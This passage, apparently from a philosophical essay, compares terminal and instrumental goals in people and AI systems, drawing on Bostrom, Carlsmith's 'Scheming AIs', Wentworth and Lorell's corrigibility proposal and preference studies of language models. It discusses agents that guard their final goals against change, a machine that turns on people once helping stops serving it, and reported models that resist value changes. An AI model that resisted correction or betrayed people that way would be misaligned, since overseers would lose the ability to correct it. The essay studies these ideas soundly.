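The van driver gave up his job in a day although much of his life depended on it, so the number of dependents alone can't determine how hard a goal is to give up. The prize replaced his wages, and his routines no longer mattered once he had no shifts to work. The difficulty should depend on how many dependents would still be harmed once the person had the best available substitute. For the injured runner, that number may be high at first and fall as she makes friends at the rowing club.

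## What AI systems show about minds with and without a place for terminal goals

We can't look inside an injured runner to see how her goals are arranged, but we can look inside a simple computer program, because a programmer arranged its goals. For example, a program can play noughts and crosses by working through every possible continuation and scoring each finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Those scores are its terminal goals, and taking the centre square is only a means. If the programmer swaps the 1 and the −1, the same search finds ways to lose. So a system can have a separate place for terminal goals, but it is harder to say whether an intelligent mind must have one, or whether the human mind does.

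### Final goals and their protection

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) assumes that an intelligent agent has final goals, and he defends two theses about them. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. He imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, the sand counter and a machine that calculates the digits of pi both have a reason to stay in existence and acquire resources.

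Bostrom adds that agents have a reason to protect their final goals. If the sand counter came to prefer counting stars, it would count fewer grains of sand, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. This applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will often revise its subgoals as it learns more.

*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the matching claim about means: in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. Their example is a coffee-fetching robot that avoids being flattened by a truck because a flattened robot can't deliver coffee, not because it fears death. If sacrificing itself were the best way to deliver the coffee, it might do so more readily than a person would.

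The miser and the banker who longs for the sea don't fit this picture. An account of human motivation has to explain such people even if, as Yudkowsky and Soares could say, their minds aren't functioning well. And a lasting attachment to a means isn't always a malfunction. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the most successful agents had a permanent dislike of thirst, although water was only a means to food. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an agent smart and knowledgeable enough to work out what is useful at each moment, and people often aren't.

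Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may have a further final goal, such as becoming someone who cares about another person in that way. He also lists cases in which a machine would have reason to change its own final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others who could see this would trust it more. It might also delete part of its goals if that part used a lot of memory and would rarely affect a decision. So even on Bostrom's account, whether an agent protects a goal depends on its circumstances as well as on whether the goal is final.

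### Clean and messy minds

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two ways a system could pursue goals. A system with clean goal-directedness has what he calls a goal slot, and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. The noughts-and-crosses program is like this. In a system with messy goal-directedness, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular situations. This makes it hard to say which parts are terminal goals and which are instrumental goals, beliefs or skills.

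Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. People can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, and often do a decent job the first time. But someone may also have no wish for a biscuit until she passes the jar, and then reach into it without having decided to. He thinks this messiness has advantages. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same rules might fail him if he switched to cryptocurrencies.

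In Carlsmith's most useful example, two men with similar strength and intelligence apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys the work for its own sake. If their minds were clean, only the contents of the goal slot would differ, and Bob could do the job as well as Fred. Carlsmith expects Fred to do it better because Bob's compassion would interfere with his abilities. Horror would distract him, and he would push the animals into their cages less roughly. Carlsmith accepts that this doesn't always happen, since some spies work effectively for governments they despise.

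If human minds are messy, that is evidence against the idea that people store terminal goals in a separate place, but some wants could still survive the loss of everything they serve. Bob might go on caring about animals whatever else changed in his life, even if no one could find a separate place in his brain for that concern. Messiness is also a problem for the relational account. To measure how much Bob's compassion influences his career, one would have to change only his compassion, which may be impossible if it is also part of his patience and his habits of attention.

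Heylighen thinks that language models select intermediate steps that are plausible given what the models have learned from human writing, rather than deriving them from an overall goal. Suppose a couple ask a model to plan their wedding and it suggests booking a hall. It may do so because halls usually come up at that point in such plans. The removal test can still show whether the step depends on the goal. If the couple say they have decided to elope and the hall disappears from the plan, the hall was there for the sake of the party, however the model arrived at it. A system can therefore treat something as a means without having a goal slot.

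### Gathering resources and spending them

Ngo objects that Bostrom's picture tends to split the future into two phases. An agent first builds up its power to achieve its goals, then devotes everything to whatever it values. He doesn't claim that terminal goals must lead to this, but he expects it whenever an agent's goal is one for which more is always better.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible within thirty years and doesn't mind when it gets them. It has 100 units of resources, which grow by 10 per cent a year, and each unit makes one paperclip. It gets 100 paperclips if it uses everything at once and about 1,745 if it waits until the end, so it should make none until then. A woman who wants a good dinner every evening can't wait like this, because thirty years of dinners on the last night would be no use to her, yet she may want the dinners entirely for their own sake.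 So the two phases come from a particular sort of terminal goal and from the gains from waiting, and someone could reject the phases without rejecting terminal goals.

Ngo proposes instead that agents form their values while they gather resources. People begin with vague values in childhood and develop them in directions that turn out to be useful. A woman might build a boatyard to pay for a sailing trip round the world and find, when she can afford the trip after decades of saving, that she cares more about the boatyard.

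The reader who compared goals to a growing charity replied that an agent able to prevent this drift without giving anything up would do so. On this view, Bostrom's picture describes what minds approach as they become more rational, even if it doesn't describe people now. But a person has to know what her goals are before she can protect them. If a girl of seven could freeze her goals, she might spend her life trying to own a horse and live next door to her best friend. She would probably object if told that she would stop caring about horses, but what she wants may be too vague to determine which later changes go against it and which fulfil it. Bostrom concedes something similar when he suggests that people let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The reply is strongest for an agent whose goals are exact from the beginning, like the sand counter, and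 weakest for a child.

### A mind with only instrumental goals

Ngo wants to drop the terminal category from descriptions of people. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell asked whether one could build a mind without it. They start from their example of the baker, whose instrumental goal of getting cocoa differs in form from a terminal goal because it mustn't interfere with the rest of the work on the cake.

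The next example is a chef whose only terminal goal is the long-term success of his restaurant. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes an instrumental goal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that might be useful for other dishes. Other chefs are working beside him, so he puts the leftover eggs where they expect to find them, or tells them where the eggs are. Almost every dish requires clean plates, counter space and money. He leaves these available to his colleagues, whereas a chef who cared only about his own cake might seize all three. He also wipes down a counter when he is the best person to do it.

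Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a mind could do without the terminal goal at the top. As in the restaurant, a few things are useful for most of what people want to do. A mind that avoided interfering with these widely shared subgoals would mostly avoid interfering with anyone. Its highest goals would be of the same kind as its instrumental ones, with the same built-in constraints. They hope that an AI system like this would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would keep its conduct easy to understand and wouldn't obstruct people who wanted to correct it. They present this as a line of research, and nobody has yet written down exactly what form an instrumental goal takes. One experiment they propose is to train many copies of a system to work together and see what happens.

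Max Harms, another AI researcher, objected that such an agent would gather resources and respect no one. In the restaurant example, the chef leaves plates for his colleagues because their dishes contribute to the success he wants, but Wentworth and Lorell admit that he might be perfectly willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. If he stops caring about the restaurant, the usefulness of money gives him no more reason to leave it for others than to take it himself. Bostrom had already warned against relying on such good behaviour, since a machine that calculated pi might help people while that produced more digits and turn on them once it didn't.

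To make the agent considerate, its designers would have to make other people's subgoals matter to it. But suppose it learned that helping other people served none of its other goals. If it stopped helping, Harms would be right. If it kept helping, its concern for others would pass the removal test, and it would have a terminal goal, though one with unusual constraints. Goals that support one another strongly enough could last without any underived priority, as in the variant of the choir example, but this mutual support wouldn't make them considerate.

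### Whether rationality requires keeping one's goals

Philosophers have also disputed Bostrom's claim that agents protect their final goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (choosing suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality, which they argue doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

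Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday. That night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She therefore never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. Southan and colleagues don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes a person more likely to achieve it, but they claim that Ronya isn't irrational for giving hers up.

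The main reply, from a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, uses another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. The critic says she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Pressing it is therefore a necessary means, just like buying the paint.

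Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to get rid of something she will need tomorrow, such as the paint. But they make an exception when she gives up the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unpainted, painting it will no longer be her goal. The critic answers that means-rationality depends on whether she takes the necessary means, not on whether she later fails at a goal she still has.

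Who is right depends on what Marian's goal is. Suppose she has an 80 per cent chance of finishing the wall if she keeps the goal, and success is worth 1. She could instead adopt the goal of leaving the wall alone, which she would be certain to achieve.

| How Marian judges tomorrow | Value of keeping her goal | Value of adopting the easy goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has today | 0.8 | 0 |
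| By the goal she will have tomorrow | 0.8 | 1 |

If Marian wants the wall to be blue, she should use the first row and press the button. If she only wants to succeed at whatever she is trying to do, she should use the second row and change her goal at once. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that an agent that only wants to succeed would always want to give itself very easy goals. Southan answered that the paper assumes neither rule. According to the paper, failing at an abandoned goal doesn't count against abandoning it, so Marian may either press the button or change her goal.

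A goal like this is probably not what people usually mean by wanting something. One commenter argued that a goal should work like a desire, leading the agent to arrange the future to achieve it. Someone who says his goal is to finish a report, but wouldn't mind losing all interest in it before it's done, doesn't seem to want it finished. Southan agreed that this was the part of the argument that needed more work. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supports a weaker version of Bostrom's claim. He finds that even if an agent's intrinsic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality gives it some bias towards keeping them. An agent could have this bias without being strictly required to keep its desires.

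People can want something for its own sake without wanting to go on wanting it. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him indifferent to murder, because he wanted nobody to commit murder, including his future self. Someone who loves chocolate for its taste might gladly take a pill that ended her craving, yet her want could be just as terminal as his. A medical student might also refuse a pill that ended her interest in anatomy, though she studies it only to become a doctor. So how strongly people defend a goal is poor evidence of whether it is terminal. The same caution applies to language models, since researchers have reported that some resist attempts to change their values.

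### What language models prefer

People tire of answering thousands of questions, so some tests are much easier to run on language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

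They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a parrot has an average utility of 2 and a bicycle has 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

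Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle of preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin tosses would produce a circle a quarter of the time. This suggests that a single scale can describe most of these models' stated preferences. But a single scale can rank means as well as ends. Someone who valued a train ticket, a salary and a house only for what they led to could still rank them without a circle.

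In another test, Mazeika and colleagues gave the models situations in which one state could lead to another. They checked whether the models' utilities fitted a value function, which counts both what a state yields immediately and what it leads to. The fit was better for larger models, and the researchers concluded that the models valued some outcomes as means to other outcomes.

As with the eater and the earner, numbers that fit a value function don't by themselves show where the rewards are. Suppose that working hard gives someone a 70 per cent chance of promotion, and idling gives her a 20 per cent chance. A model that assigns 10 to promotion and 0 to no promotion should assign 7 to working hard and 2 to idling, if these have value only as means. If hard work also had a reward of 1 of its own, the numbers would be 8 and 2, which would fit a value function equally well.

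It would help to run a removal test, in which the experimenter tells the model that the promotion has already gone to someone else and asks it to choose again between working hard and idling. If the model valued these options only as means to promotion, it should become indifferent between them. If it still chose hard work, the experimenter would have to rule out the other benefits of work as the reason, as with the lottery winners. She would also have to check whether the model's answers predicted what it did when given a task. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model trained on human writing may have learned what people say about hard work without wanting anything similar.

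### From machines to people

Language models provide limited evidence for a theory of human goals. If a model describes promotion as an end and work as a means, it may be repeating a distinction that people make when they talk, and people may be wrong about themselves. In that case, its answers are not independent evidence. A model's goals also may not develop as a person's do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people differ even in which goals they choose when they direct their own learning.

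Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a more general reason for caution. He follows Aristotle in distinguishing natural things from artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because their ends come from designers, training and users. If he is right, nothing in a language model corresponds to a baby's hunger.

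However, where a goal came from doesn't determine how it relates to other goals. An engineer could in principle copy the arrangement of a person's wants, and the copy's ends would still come from outside in Fourie's sense. Parents and teachers also give children many of their goals, and some of these become as much the child's own as anything she was born with. The comparison depends on whether the two systems have the same structure, which has to be established separately for people.

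The noughts-and-crosses program therefore shows that a mind could have a place for terminal goals, and a working version of Wentworth and Lorell's agent would show that a mind could work without one. Neither would show which arrangement people have, but machines can suggest what to look for. If people have something like a goal slot, someone who badly needs the money should do a job as well as an equally able person who loves the work. If wants and abilities are as mixed as Carlsmith thinks, the person who needs the money should do it worse, even when she tries just as hard. An employer could begin to test this by comparing people with the same training and test scores who took the same job for different reasons.
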